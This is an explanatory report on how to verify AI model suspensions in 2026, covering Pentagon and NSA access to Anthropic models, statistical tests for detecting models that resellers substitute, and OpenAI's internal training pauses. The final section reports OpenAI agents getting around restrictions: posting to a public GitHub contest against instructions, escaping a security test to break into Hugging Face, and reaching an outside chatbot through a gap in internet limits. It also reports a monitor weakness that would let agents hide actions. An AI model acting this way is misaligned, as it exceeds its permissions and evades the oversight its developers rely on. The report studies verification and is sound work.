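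On 5 October, a Pentagon official told the BBC that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". MyJoyOnline carried the report as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. The BBC had asked because several people, including contractors and former defence officials, had said the military was still using Claude and had done so as recently as the previous week, including in operations against Iran. One added that employees had used Anthropic's tools, including Mythos, throughout the dispute.

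The BBC's reports of use in late September are compatible with the announced halt by 5 October and with Michael's 90%. The tension is over Maven. Several of the BBC's sources said the Pentagon used Claude through Maven, but the BBC doesn't clearly say this was still happening in September, and one source was describing a demonstration from earlier in the year. Michael may have been right about Maven while people elsewhere in the department were still using Claude.

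MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* quotes the same sentence from a Pentagon spokesperson. The second report shows that the department stood by its wording, but both reports rely on one press office, which didn't say when use had ended or whether the NSA and Mythos were included. Michael had treated Mythos as a separate matter in May.

Michael was less categorical six weeks later. Asked on CNBC on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he said it wasn't using the model for war or supply-chain activities, or for the things Anthropic refuses to do. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) includes the exchange. His reply doesn't rule out office work, research or defensive security, and someone who knew that all use had ended could have answered "no". But he may have been speaking loosely.

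### June: the NSA loses Mythos 5

The June directive, by contrast, led the provider to withdraw access. American analysts at the NSA stood to lose the model even though the directive barred only foreign nationals from using it.

One unnamed source told Defense One that some NSA analysts had been told they would lose access. Another said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions of the technology under prior arrangements. The official quoted by the Economist's editor said the NSA's red teams, which attack its own networks to find weaknesses, no longer had Mythos because their authority to use it came through Glasswing.

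These accounts can be reconciled. The directive named Mythos 5, so teams with their own arrangements for Mythos Preview may have kept it while those relying on Glasswing lost access. Lin also found it undisputed that Anthropic has no access to its technology once a customer has deployed it in a national security system, so Anthropic couldn't have remotely switched off an earlier version if one was running there. None of the published accounts describes where the NSA's Mythos ran. A notice that analysts will lose a model is also weaker evidence that access ended than a failed request from one of them.

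On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some users. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, published by DeepLearning.AI, describes them as "select government organizations", but according to other coverage they were more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The discrepancy is hard to resolve without a list of recipients. Permission to restore access doesn't prove that Anthropic restored it that day, or that the NSA was among the recipients. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick mentioned "significant progress" in his letter to the company, which is evidence about the negotiations.

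Someone outside the approved organisations who requested Mythos 5 every day in June would have seen only refusals before the directive, during the suspension and after the partial return.

### Comparing the evidence

| Evidence | What it can confirm | Who has reason to shade it | Delay in these cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed officials | That an agency has a model or has lost it | Officials for or against working with Anthropic | Days to weeks |
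| Letters and orders | That an order exists, its terms and its date | The sender, when giving reasons | About a day |
| Procurement records | That a contract exists, or that a supplier has promised to stop | Suppliers who want to keep their contracts | Months, or never published |
| Court papers | Facts that neither side disputes | Both sides | Six months for Lin's main ruling |
| Statements to legislators | That an agency's head acknowledged using a model | The agency, and the legislator who repeats it | About two months after the first leak |

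Unnamed officials were the fastest source and the only one to reveal the NSA's access in April. Their motives varied. Axios describes some defence officials who distrusted Anthropic and others in the administration who wanted the fight to end so they could use its tools. An official in the second group had a reason to publicise the NSA's interest in Mythos, and so did Anthropic, because it made the company look indispensable. The report may still be true, but two sources from the same group would be weaker evidence than two with opposing interests.

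A letter is good evidence that an order was issued, but it does little to show that anyone complied. The Pentagon announced on 5 March that it had notified Anthropic, a day after the notice arrived, according to Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). In June, a US official confirmed within a day that the Commerce Department had sent its directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

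Procurement records come closer to showing actual use. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the Pentagon asked some contractors to certify that they weren't using Anthropic's products, and told some to remove them from certain systems. But according to Mondaq, contractors didn't have to do either until a contracting officer directed them to in writing. A missing certificate could therefore mean either that a company still used Claude or that no one had asked for one.

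A company can also sign an inaccurate certificate in good faith, because it may not know that a supplier's product contains Claude. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to look for such indirect uses of Anthropic's technology. Companies' public statements were vaguer than certificates. In March, an investor described defence technology companies as "in active processes" to replace Claude, but Capital Brief reported this under the headline *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. Contract databases might not show Mythos if an agency had received it through an early-access programme.

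The court papers are the most reliable of these sources on the matters they cover. Each side had lawyers looking for errors in the other's account, so a fact that neither disputed is probably true. Lin's order established that US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and that the Pentagon had awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. It also established that the limits on military use were only contractual, and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. She ruled against Anthropic on certain claims because neither side disputed that some of the agencies it had sued had taken no relevant action or only interim measures. Some of those agencies may have had no Claude to remove, but the ruling still shows that responses varied to an order covering every federal agency.

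Both parties had reasons to be selective. The Pentagon was arguing that Claude was dangerous, so evidence that it still relied on Claude would have hurt its case. Lin cited continuing talks about Mythos as a reason to doubt that the government really feared sabotage. Anthropic had a reason to play down its control over deployed models, but the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

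Litigation can also make it harder to tell which ban was in force. Hegseth had relied on two statutes. Lin blocked the measures before her in March and ruled them unlawful on 27 August. The federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the designation under the other statute, and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. So Anthropic's win before Lin didn't mean the Pentagon had to allow Claude again.

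Neither court had to decide whether the NSA was using Mythos or when the last military office stopped using Claude. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). A rehearing would concern the legality of the designation, so it probably wouldn't produce the usage logs that could settle either question.

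## Resellers and substitute models: testing which model is answering

When a provider withdraws a model, other companies can go on using its name. A programmer who requests "claude-fable-5" through another company's service may get an answer from a different model. She may also get an error while the model is running normally, because the service has closed or lost its account with the provider. She has to identify which model wrote an answer before she can use it as evidence about "claude-fable-5". Researchers have developed several tests for this, but most need answers collected before the suspension, and many can wrongly indicate a different model when only the settings have changed.

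### What resellers sell

The problem is worst with resellers, which often operate without the provider's permission. They attract customers whom the provider refuses to serve or who want a lower price. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, traced how far academics rely on unofficial resellers. They started with 2,113 papers with public code from two 2024 conferences and found 92 projects that used a language model through an API, 21 of which sent requests to an unofficial reseller. The researchers then searched GitHub for other projects that used those resellers' addresses, and repeated the search until no new resellers turned up. They ended with 17 resellers and 187 papers.

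Individuals who didn't properly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results. Requests to those four now fail whether or not the models they sold are still running.

Zhang and colleagues then tested eight models at each of three popular resellers, for 24 combinations. In 11 of them (45.8%), the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. Two resellers' "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small model that anyone can download, and another's "GPT-4o-mini" resembled Qwen2.5-7B, which is similarly small.

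Not all 11 look like fraud. In four cases, the answers matched a larger or newer model than the one the customer had ordered, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A reseller trying to save money has no obvious reason to do that, so these may be errors in the test, or the reseller may have used whatever was available. The test is also less reliable at identifying the substitute than at detecting a mismatch, because the software always picks the nearest model in its library, even if none is close. It matched one reseller's "DeepSeek-Chat" to Google's Gemma at a distance of 23.4, whereas the genuine DeepSeek-Chat was 11.8 from its own entry. This is good evidence that the reseller wasn't simply passing on DeepSeek-Chat, but weak evidence that it was using Gemma.

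Passing the identity test doesn't guarantee the same service either. All three resellers passed it for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but their versions scored about 37% on a set of medical exam questions, while Google's own API scored 83.8%. The resellers' scores were nearly identical, which suggests a common cause, perhaps a shared supplier or setting, but Zhang and colleagues could not establish one.

Substitution can also be a sensible precaution. During the Fable 5 suspension, *I Checked Why Claude Fable 5 Was Suspended 4 Days After Launch* (tokenmixai, 2026) advised developers to send demanding Claude work to Opus 4.8 and to log both the model requested and the model that answered. The post's author works for TokenMix, which offers several companies' models through one interface. The post ends with the question of whether a product should show users the fallback or serve Opus silently. If a company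 served Opus silently, its customers could have believed that Fable 5 was working throughout the suspension.

### Asking the model its name

Asking a model to identify itself is an unreliable test. Many models learn during training to give their name or their developer's, but an operator can easily change the answer with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's question. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) told models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba that they were Meta's LLaMA. The models then identified themselves correctly much less often, although some contradicted the instruction.

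Even an accurate reply is usually too general to identify the exact model. Models in the same study gave their family and developer but rarely their version, and they correctly answered questions about their size less than 5% of the time. When Classmethod asked Fable 5 for its name after the suspension, it replied only that it was Claude. If a reseller's model promptly replies that it is Claude Fable 5, the reseller may have instructed it to say so.

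### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) frames the problem as a statistical test. The tester sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to a trusted copy of the model and to the suspect service. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so each prompt produces a distribution of possible answers. The null hypothesis is that the trusted copy's distribution, P, equals the suspect service's distribution, Q, for every prompt in the test.

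The test needs a measure of how far apart the two sets of answers are. Gao and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the similarity of answers within each set to the similarity between the sets:

D = S(P,P) + S(Q,Q) − 2 × S(P,Q)

Here S(P,Q) is the average similarity between an answer drawn from P and one drawn from Q. In the version that worked best, the similarity of two answers is the number of positions where they have the same token (a word or part of a word).

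Suppose the prompt asks for a number and both models answer with a single token. The trusted model answers "7" 80% of the time and "3" 20% of the time. The suspect model answers "7" 30% of the time and "3" 70% of the time. Two answers from the trusted model agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and two from the suspect agree with probability 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58. One answer from each agrees with probability 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38. So D = 0.68 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.38 = 0.50. D would be zero if the two models had the same answer probabilities.

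With real samples, D is rarely exactly zero, even for identical models. The tester therefore pools all the answers, splits them at random into two new sets, and recalculates D, repeating the process perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of these random splits give a D as large as the original, the tester rejects the hypothesis that the models are the same.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected altered versions of a model about three times in four (median power 77.4%). The alterations included watermarking, which hides a statistical mark in the text, and quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. Complete swaps were easier to detect. Among 13 models, the test always detected a swap, except for some within Meta's Llama family, which it detected about 75% of the time. The most likely substitute for Fable 5 was another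 Claude model, so that swap might also have been harder to detect.

Gao and colleagues then tested nine companies selling access to four Llama models in summer 2024. Of the 31 combinations of company and model, 11 gave answers that differed significantly from those of the weights Meta had published. Each test cost less than a dollar. The sellers included established cloud companies, and a difference could result from quantisation or a software error as well as from deliberate substitution. Some services' answers differed more from those of Meta's weights than an entirely different model's answers would have.

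A seller can make detection much harder by swapping models for only some requests. If it sends a share r of requests to another model, D falls to r² times its value for a complete swap. With one request in ten diverted, D is 1% as large, and a sample of 250 answers will probably miss the substitution. Cai and colleagues found that the test could be weak even against a complete swap, detecting quantised versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time.

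### Fingerprints from chosen questions

Gao and colleagues' test, model equality testing (MET), works with almost any prompt but needs a lot of text. LLMmap, by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, needs only eight questions, chosen because different models answer them in characteristic ways. It converts the answers into a list of numbers and finds the nearest model in its library. Zhang and colleagues used LLMmap on the resellers. They also checked it on six services they had set up themselves, three honest and three that substituted other models. LLMmap missed 5% of the substitutions and gave false alarms on the honest services 3% of the time. MET missed 18.7% and gave false alarms 4.7% of the time. At a false alarm rate of 3%, 24 honest reseller services would produce fewer than one mismatch on average, so most of the 11 mismatches are probably real differences of some kind.

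*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) identifies a model by the limits of its knowledge. Most models know common facts, and all guess at very obscure ones. On some facts in between, a model gives the same answer every time, sometimes wrongly, while other models often answer differently. The researchers ask the genuine model for numerical facts of this kind and keep the questions it answers consistently under different settings. They put those questions to the suspect service and count the answers that don't match the genuine model's.

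The test allows for some mismatches because even the genuine model doesn't always repeat its earlier answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer on 1.3% of its 224 questions, or about three. The researchers base the allowance on the highest error rate reasonably compatible with that count (a 99% upper confidence bound), which is about 4.4%, or ten questions. One reseller's "Sonnet 4.6" differed on 13.4% of the questions, roughly 30, and failed. Another's differed on 5.4%, roughly 12, and passed, because a service with a true error rate of 4.4% would often differ on at least that many by chance.

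In a check of 28 services on six reseller platforms, seven failed, six of which were sold as Claude models. Two of the failures were close to the threshold. Seven platforms sold the same Claude models at a low and a higher price, and the cheap version of Claude Opus 4.6 failed on five of them, while the expensive version failed on one. One would expect this if resellers were saving money on the cheap version, though Fang and colleagues say that finding the cause would take independent evidence.

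Other researchers have used much simpler questions. Models are bad at choosing at random, and their most common answers differ from one model to another. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models for random numbers, colours, animals, coin flips and similar things in four languages. A typical model gave its most common answer to a question 71% of the time. The survey took about 326,000 requests and cost $34.44.

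To check a claimed identity, Bruckner compares the suspect's answers with the genuine model's and accepts the claim if they are close enough. A stricter threshold accepts fewer impostors but rejects more genuine models. At the threshold where the two error rates are equal, each was 7.3% with the full set of questions and 10.6% with about 120 requests. However, the tests of genuine models compared two halves of one model's answers. When Bruckner compared the same model at two different companies, the answers in 10 of 34 pairs differed enough to look like they came from different models.

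Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use five multiple-choice questions, such as picking a letter or a colour. They put each question to the genuine model 1,000 times and to the suspect service 50 times. For each question, a chi-squared test compares the observed counts with those expected if both services behaved alike, and gives a p-value. A formula then combines the five p-values so that four uninformative questions don't hide the result of one very revealing question. On the four models for which the researchers varied the number of requests, 250 were enough to reach the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time.

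Comparing token probabilities would be a more direct test. Before choosing each token, a model calculates a probability for every candidate, and some providers return a few of these probabilities with the answer. The tester can then compare them instead of estimating them from repeated answers. Cai and colleagues consider this stronger than any test based on text alone, but when they surveyed providers in March 2025, Anthropic didn't return any probabilities and OpenAI returned the top 20. The method would therefore have been of little use for Fable 5 unless Anthropic had changed its policy.

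### False alarms from changed settings

| Test | Requests to the suspect service | Substitutes missed | False alarms, same settings | False alarms, changed settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MET | About 250 | 18.7% | 4.7% | 29 of 30 |
| LLMmap | 8 | 5% | 3% | 19 of 30 |
| KBF | 105 to 681 questions, up to ten per request | 0 of 155 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 30 |
| Bruckner's one-word answers | About 120 | 10.6% | 10.6% | No figure |
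| Miao's five questions | 250 | About 0.5% | 5% by design | 0% to 100%, depending on the change |

The last column is the most worrying. Fang and colleagues tried the first three tests on genuine models under six set-ups. Most set-ups gave the model a role, such as customer support, and changed the temperature, which controls how random its answers are. MET gave a false alarm almost every time because it checks whether the distributions of answers are the same, and a new system prompt changes them. A difference in answers therefore doesn't prove that the model is different.

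KBF's developers reported its perfect score and also ran the comparison with its rivals. In their tests, LLMmap made more errors than Zhang and colleagues found, with 5 false alarms in 16 trials even when the settings were unchanged. An independent test of KBF would be very valuable.

Miao and colleagues gave their own method a harder test by keeping the model the same and changing only the instructions or settings. Small changes, such as telling Claude Sonnet 5.5 that it was a helpful assistant, caused false alarms in at most 31% of trials. Moderate changes, such as asking for answers in lower case, caused them in at least 99% of trials with DeepSeek Flash. An honest reseller that adds its own line to every request could easily fail the test.

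### Fable 5 for sale on 20 June

Suppose a reseller offered access to Claude Fable 5 on 20 June 2026, eight days into the suspension. The first three tests in the table already existed, but all of them need reference samples, which are answers collected while the model's identity was certain. The public could use Fable 5 only from 9 June to the evening of 12 June. The weights were never public, so nobody outside could run a trusted copy later. A tester who hadn't saved suitable answers during those four days would have needed to get them from someone else.

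Collecting reference answers from Fable 5 would have been cheap. According to tokenmixai, the model cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, five times what Miao and colleagues paid for Claude Sonnet 5.5. If the answers were of similar length, their 5,000 reference requests would have cost about $4.80 on Fable 5, and each later check about 24 cents. If Simon Willison's script, which timed the withdrawal, had asked for a random number instead of sending "hi", it would also have collected a small fingerprint of the model.

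The tester should also record the date, access route, temperature, reasoning setting and system prompt, and collect samples on at least two days to see how much the genuine service varies. On 20 June she sends the same questions to the reseller and to Opus 4.8 directly through Anthropic. Opus 4.8 is the obvious candidate for the substitute because Anthropic's error message recommended it, and it is still available for comparison.

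If the reseller's answers match Opus 4.8 and not the Fable 5 reference, the case is fairly clear. Other results can mislead her.

| What is really happening | What the tester sees | The wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The reseller sends Fable requests to Opus 4.8 | Good answers under Fable's name | Fable 5 is still running |
| The reseller has real access but adds its own system prompt | Answers unlike the reference | The reseller is selling a fake |
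| The provider has added a safety filter since 12 June | More refusals than in the reference | Another model has replaced Fable 5 |
| The reseller replays answers it saved before the suspension | Answers that match the reference | Fable 5 is still running |

An identity test can detect the fallback in the first row. A system prompt added by the reseller is harder to account for because the tester can't see it. She can put the same questions to another model that the reseller sells and that is still available from its provider. If that model also fails to match its official version, the reseller is probably changing the requests or settings, and the failure under Fable's name is weaker evidence of a substitute model.

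A safety filter's effect on a test depends on how the test treats refusals. Miao and colleagues count unusable answers as their own category, so a rise in refusals can cause an alarm. Fang and colleagues leave such answers out, and Bruckner excludes refusals so that changes to safety measures don't affect the fingerprint. But if refusals are left out, a service that refused half the questions could still pass based on its answers to the other half.

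The tester should keep her questions private, because a reseller can't replay Fable's saved answers to questions it has never seen. Private questions also protect against a trick that Cai and colleagues describe, in which a dishonest service recognises well-known test questions and sends only those to the genuine model. During a complete suspension the reseller has no genuine model to send them to, so testing is easier than usual in this respect.

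An offer that passes the test may still be fake, especially if genuine offers are rare. Suppose the tester thinks that one such offer in 100 is genuine, and uses a test with Bruckner's error rates for 120 requests. Out of 10,000 offers, about 89 of the 100 genuine ones would pass, but so would about 1,049 of the 9,900 fakes. An offer that passes would therefore have only about an 8% chance of being genuine (89 in 1,138). The tester would want a second, different test before announcing that the suspended model was still available. A closely related model such as Opus 4.8 might also pass more often than the average substitute in Bruckner's sample.

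Even a convincing match would not show how the reseller had gained access. It could have been using an account that Anthropic had missed or a copy of the weights. From 26 June, a reseller might also have passed a test for Fable 5 by using the account of an organisation that had regained access to Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model.

A tester with no reference samples of Fable 5 can still compare the reseller's "Fable 5" with every model that remains available. A close match with one of them is strong evidence that the label is false. If none matches, the reseller could be serving Fable 5 or a familiar model behind an unfamiliar system prompt, and the tester can't tell which.

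### Was Fable 5 worse after its return?

Within days of Anthropic bringing Fable 5 back on 1 July, some users complained that the model had got worse on Anthropic's own service. According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, they said it refused basic biology questions and was more restricted in coding. Anthropic replied on X that some routine coding tasks would fall back to Opus 4.8, and that it would try in the coming weeks to distinguish misuse from legitimate requests more accurately.

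So some of these users were probably right that they were getting weaker answers, but the model itself may not have changed. Vercel described it as the same model with updated classifiers, and a classifier that diverts a programmer's work to Opus 4.8 can make the service noticeably worse without any change to Fable's weights. Complaints aren't enough to tell whether the model changed or the classifiers did. They also come mainly from dissatisfied users, and at the time users were also unhappy about new limits on how much they could use the model without paying extra.

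A tester with reference samples from June could separate the explanations by first sorting the questions by type. Harmless questions, such as asking for a random colour, shouldn't trigger a classifier. If the answers to these still match the June samples, the underlying model probably hasn't changed much. If not, Anthropic may have altered the model, its system prompt or its default settings. For routine coding tasks, the tester would compare the July answers with Fable's June answers and current answers from Opus 4.8. For biology questions, she could count refusals.

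Mixing all the questions together would give a misleading result. Someone could take a difference caused entirely by the coding tasks as proof that Anthropic had replaced the model. Testing only harmless questions would show no change even if most of a security researcher's requests were being diverted to another model.

The same difficulty affects a formula by Miao and colleagues that looks made for this case. If a service has announced its fallback, the formula estimates the share π of requests that go to it, by finding the mixture

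(1 − π) × Fable's answers + π × Opus's answers

that best fits the answers received. In simulations with 50 answers to each question and half of all requests diverted, the estimate was typically off by about six percentage points. With 500 answers the error fell below two points. But the formula assumes that every request has the same chance of being diverted. Anthropic's classifiers choose by content, so five harmless questions would give an estimate near zero for everyone.

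Fang and colleagues' test also has trouble detecting small shares of diverted requests. Run twice, it reached a 95% detection rate only when a service diverted at least 15% to 34% of requests to a budget model, or 22% to 55% to a model of similar class. Most customers have better evidence in their own records, because Anthropic notifies users when it sends a request to Opus 4.8. A company could count those notices to learn how often its own work was affected, provided Anthropic reported every case.

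*Fable's Return and Fallout* mentions that the original Fable 5 deliberately gave poorer answers to questions about building powerful AI models, as a safeguard. The June reference answers on that subject would reflect the safeguard as much as the model. If Anthropic had since relaxed the safeguard, the returned model could look like a better one.

### Recognising a model from encrypted traffic

All these tests require someone who can query the service. An eavesdropper could instead identify the model from packet sizes and timing, as Pouryousef and colleagues did with their ten models, but a monitoring group would struggle to reproduce their conditions. Their software sent each piece of text to the user as soon as the model produced it, and changing the temperature alone reduced the classifier's accuracy from about 93% to between 75% and 89%.

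The classifier may have been recognising the serving software as well as the model. The size of the smallest burst of data in a response was nearly constant for each model and took eight different values across the ten models. The researchers suggest that the serving software adds end markers or other records that vary by model. If so, a routine software update could make an unchanged model look like a new one, and a provider could make two models look alike.

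Traffic from commercial services is harder to interpret. *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* found that packets from one commercial service didn't always contain just one token, so an observer first had to estimate how many each one held. *Whisper Leak* (2025) shows that encrypted traffic from 28 popular models, including commercial ones, can reveal the topic of a conversation. For many of the models, the attack identified 5% to 20% of the conversations on a sensitive subject such as money laundering with no false alarms. Adding random padding, sending tokens in batches and inserting extra packets each made the attack less effective, but none stopped it. Some providers have introduced initial countermeasures. Disguising the size and timing of packets to hide the topic will probably also make the model harder to recognise.

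That research also shows why a public monitor based on other people's traffic would be hard to justify. To find out whether someone still had Fable 5, the monitor would have to record connections that might also reveal what that person was asking about. Volunteers could record their own traffic, as they do for OONI, but a volunteer who still has access can read the model's answers, and 250 answers are much better evidence than packet timing.

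## OpenAI's pauses of 2026: suspensions inside a company

Several times in 2026, OpenAI stopped its own staff from using a model or halted part of the training of new ones. ChatGPT and the API kept serving customers, so outsiders could not confirm or refute any of the pauses by testing which model answered their requests.

Outsiders could not have inferred the pauses from faults in OpenAI's public services. Arkolith's *OpenAI Outage Puts Codex Reliability on Trial* lists three faults on 25 July that affected ChatGPT or the API, shortly after OpenAI had restricted some of its internal research, but these seem to have been ordinary faults.

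### What OpenAI said it had stopped

The first pause concerned a model that OpenAI had trained to work on its own for very long periods. While a small number of staff were trying it out, it kept finding ways around its restrictions. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, OpenAI said that it had cut off internal access, built new safeguards and then restored limited access. By 20 July, the model had been back in use for "several weeks". OpenAI didn't give the pause's start or end date.

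OpenAI evidently kept running the model during this pause. To test the new safeguards, it replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, and it noted that randomness might keep the model from repeating the same actions. The model must therefore have been producing new output. "Paused access" meant only that staff couldn't use the model for their work.

The second set of pauses followed an attack in July, when agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. (Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by using software tools.) On 18 August, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company described four separate restrictions:

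- Immediately after the attack it paused inference, meaning the running of trained models, for frontier models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way to run code "fairly quickly".
- It paused reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever scores well, for two weeks. This applied to its latest models intended for deployment.
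- It kept its largest planned RL run on hold.
- It paused many research jobs involving Astra, an upcoming model with strong hacking abilities, until they met a stricter security standard.

OpenAI's description of the two-week pause doesn't cover pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, or RL on models it didn't intend to release, so the pause was narrower than a halt to all training.

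OpenAI's two-week pause had already ended when ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported that the company "would pause" some training, so readers might have looked for evidence in the wrong two weeks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) correctly reported that the pause was over but the largest run was still on hold. That hold was still in force when Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) appeared on 26 August. OpenAI later said in *Path to Astra* that it had started the run on 28 August.

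In September, a research model in training used a gap in its internet restrictions to contact an outside chatbot. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that OpenAI's monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. But the run didn't stop automatically, and staff shut it down about two and a half hours later.

OpenAI then said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, in a statement quoted by the Press Trust of India. The phrase "with tool-use" could limit all three activities or only inference. NDTV took it to limit all three, in which case training that used no tools could have continued. The Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), reported simply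 that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models.

Press reports disagree on the length of this pause. The Associated Press put the decision a few hours after a disclosure on Friday 25 September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it resumed RL training and internal inference on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start on 20 September. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* also says the problem was discovered on 20 September. A Reuters report by Singh, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, dates the incident to 2 September, which is probably a typo for 20 September. Taken literally, the three starting dates give a pause of 6, 11 or 29 days.

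OpenAI announced the resumption on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. A journalist relying on the company's latest announcement in mid-October would have wrongly reported that OpenAI had stopped training its best models.

| What OpenAI paused | When | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|
| Staff use of the long-horizon model | Ended several weeks before 20 July; start unknown | 20 July, after limited access had returned |
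| RL training of the latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks, ending by 18 August | 18 August, after the pause |
| Largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | 18 August, during the hold |
| Training, evaluation and tool-using inference for the most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | About 25 September for the start, 23 October for the end |

### Traces on other people's servers

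Internal models can occasionally leave evidence in public. The long-horizon model did so in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on Slack, its internal messaging tool. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its restrictions, then submitted its method to the contest's GitHub page. Staff quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already copied the method, and at least six later record entries credit it.

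The submission's timestamp shows that the model was running at that time. OpenAI gave incidents like this one as the reason for the pause, so the pause presumably began after the submission. The submission can't show that the model then stopped.

A trace with a later date could refute a claimed pause. Singh reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and many of them probably keep server logs. If one found that a research agent had visited on 25 September, OpenAI would have to explain the visit. Proving whose agent it was would be difficult. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI models, reported that agents which appeared to come from OpenAI had tried to hack a US Department of Education website, but OpenAI hadn't confirmed this when the Los Angeles Times published its article. OpenAI's customers use agents too, so an investigator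 would also have to show that the agent came from internal research.

Evidence of this kind will probably become rarer. Since 1 October, OpenAI has trained its frontier models without live internet access, on stored copies of web pages. If the restriction works, a training run will leave no trace on outside servers, whether or not OpenAI has paused it.

### Staff and invited investigators

OpenAI's researchers could give the best testimony about a pause, because they know whether their own jobs ran. But the former employees who have publicly criticised the company have mostly been concerned with how much outside investigators are allowed to see.

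People still at OpenAI also have reason to be careful. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in his newsletter, thezvi, that the company recently fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with an outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The stated reason was some form of inappropriate information sharing in a safety collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, they might discourage an employee from telling an outsider that a "paused" run had continued.

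Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that, for that investigation, two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from another safety organisation had two days on site at first, and six in total after two further visits. (Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) The investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers." OpenAI says it also hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of the attack. Checking how the attack happened does not verify what the company stopped afterwards.

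METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, came closer to the pauses in a separate exercise from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each sent one researcher to study how OpenAI monitors its agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, under escort and on computers that stayed in the building. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors.

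This exercise almost certainly overlapped with the two-week training pause. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, and on 18 August it said the pause was over. Any two-week period between those dates includes at least a week of the exercise. So two outsiders were working with OpenAI's internal systems while the company was supposedly not running RL on its latest models, and they may well know whether that was true.

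But the two organisations were there to study the monitoring system as it stood on and before 21 July. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that the company had the right to redact. The organisations couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. Even on their own subject, they had confirmed the weaknesses affecting OpenAI's production safeguards but said they hadn't verified the company's claim to have fixed them.

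A White House official told Axios in August that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay Astra's release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). This is evidence that OpenAI told the government what it told the public, but not that anyone in government checked the claim.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his claim that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, creating a public nuisance and breaking a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, the state alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents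 more than 80 times during testing, and seeks financial penalties and court-ordered changes to the company's practices.

The case could bring out records that show whether OpenAI kept to its pauses, though it isn't about that question. If OpenAI's lawyers cite the pauses as proof that the company acted responsibly, the state can ask for the job logs from those weeks. A false announcement of a pause would also support the state's claim that OpenAI misled the public about safety. Both sides therefore have some reason to care about the dates and exact scope of the pauses.

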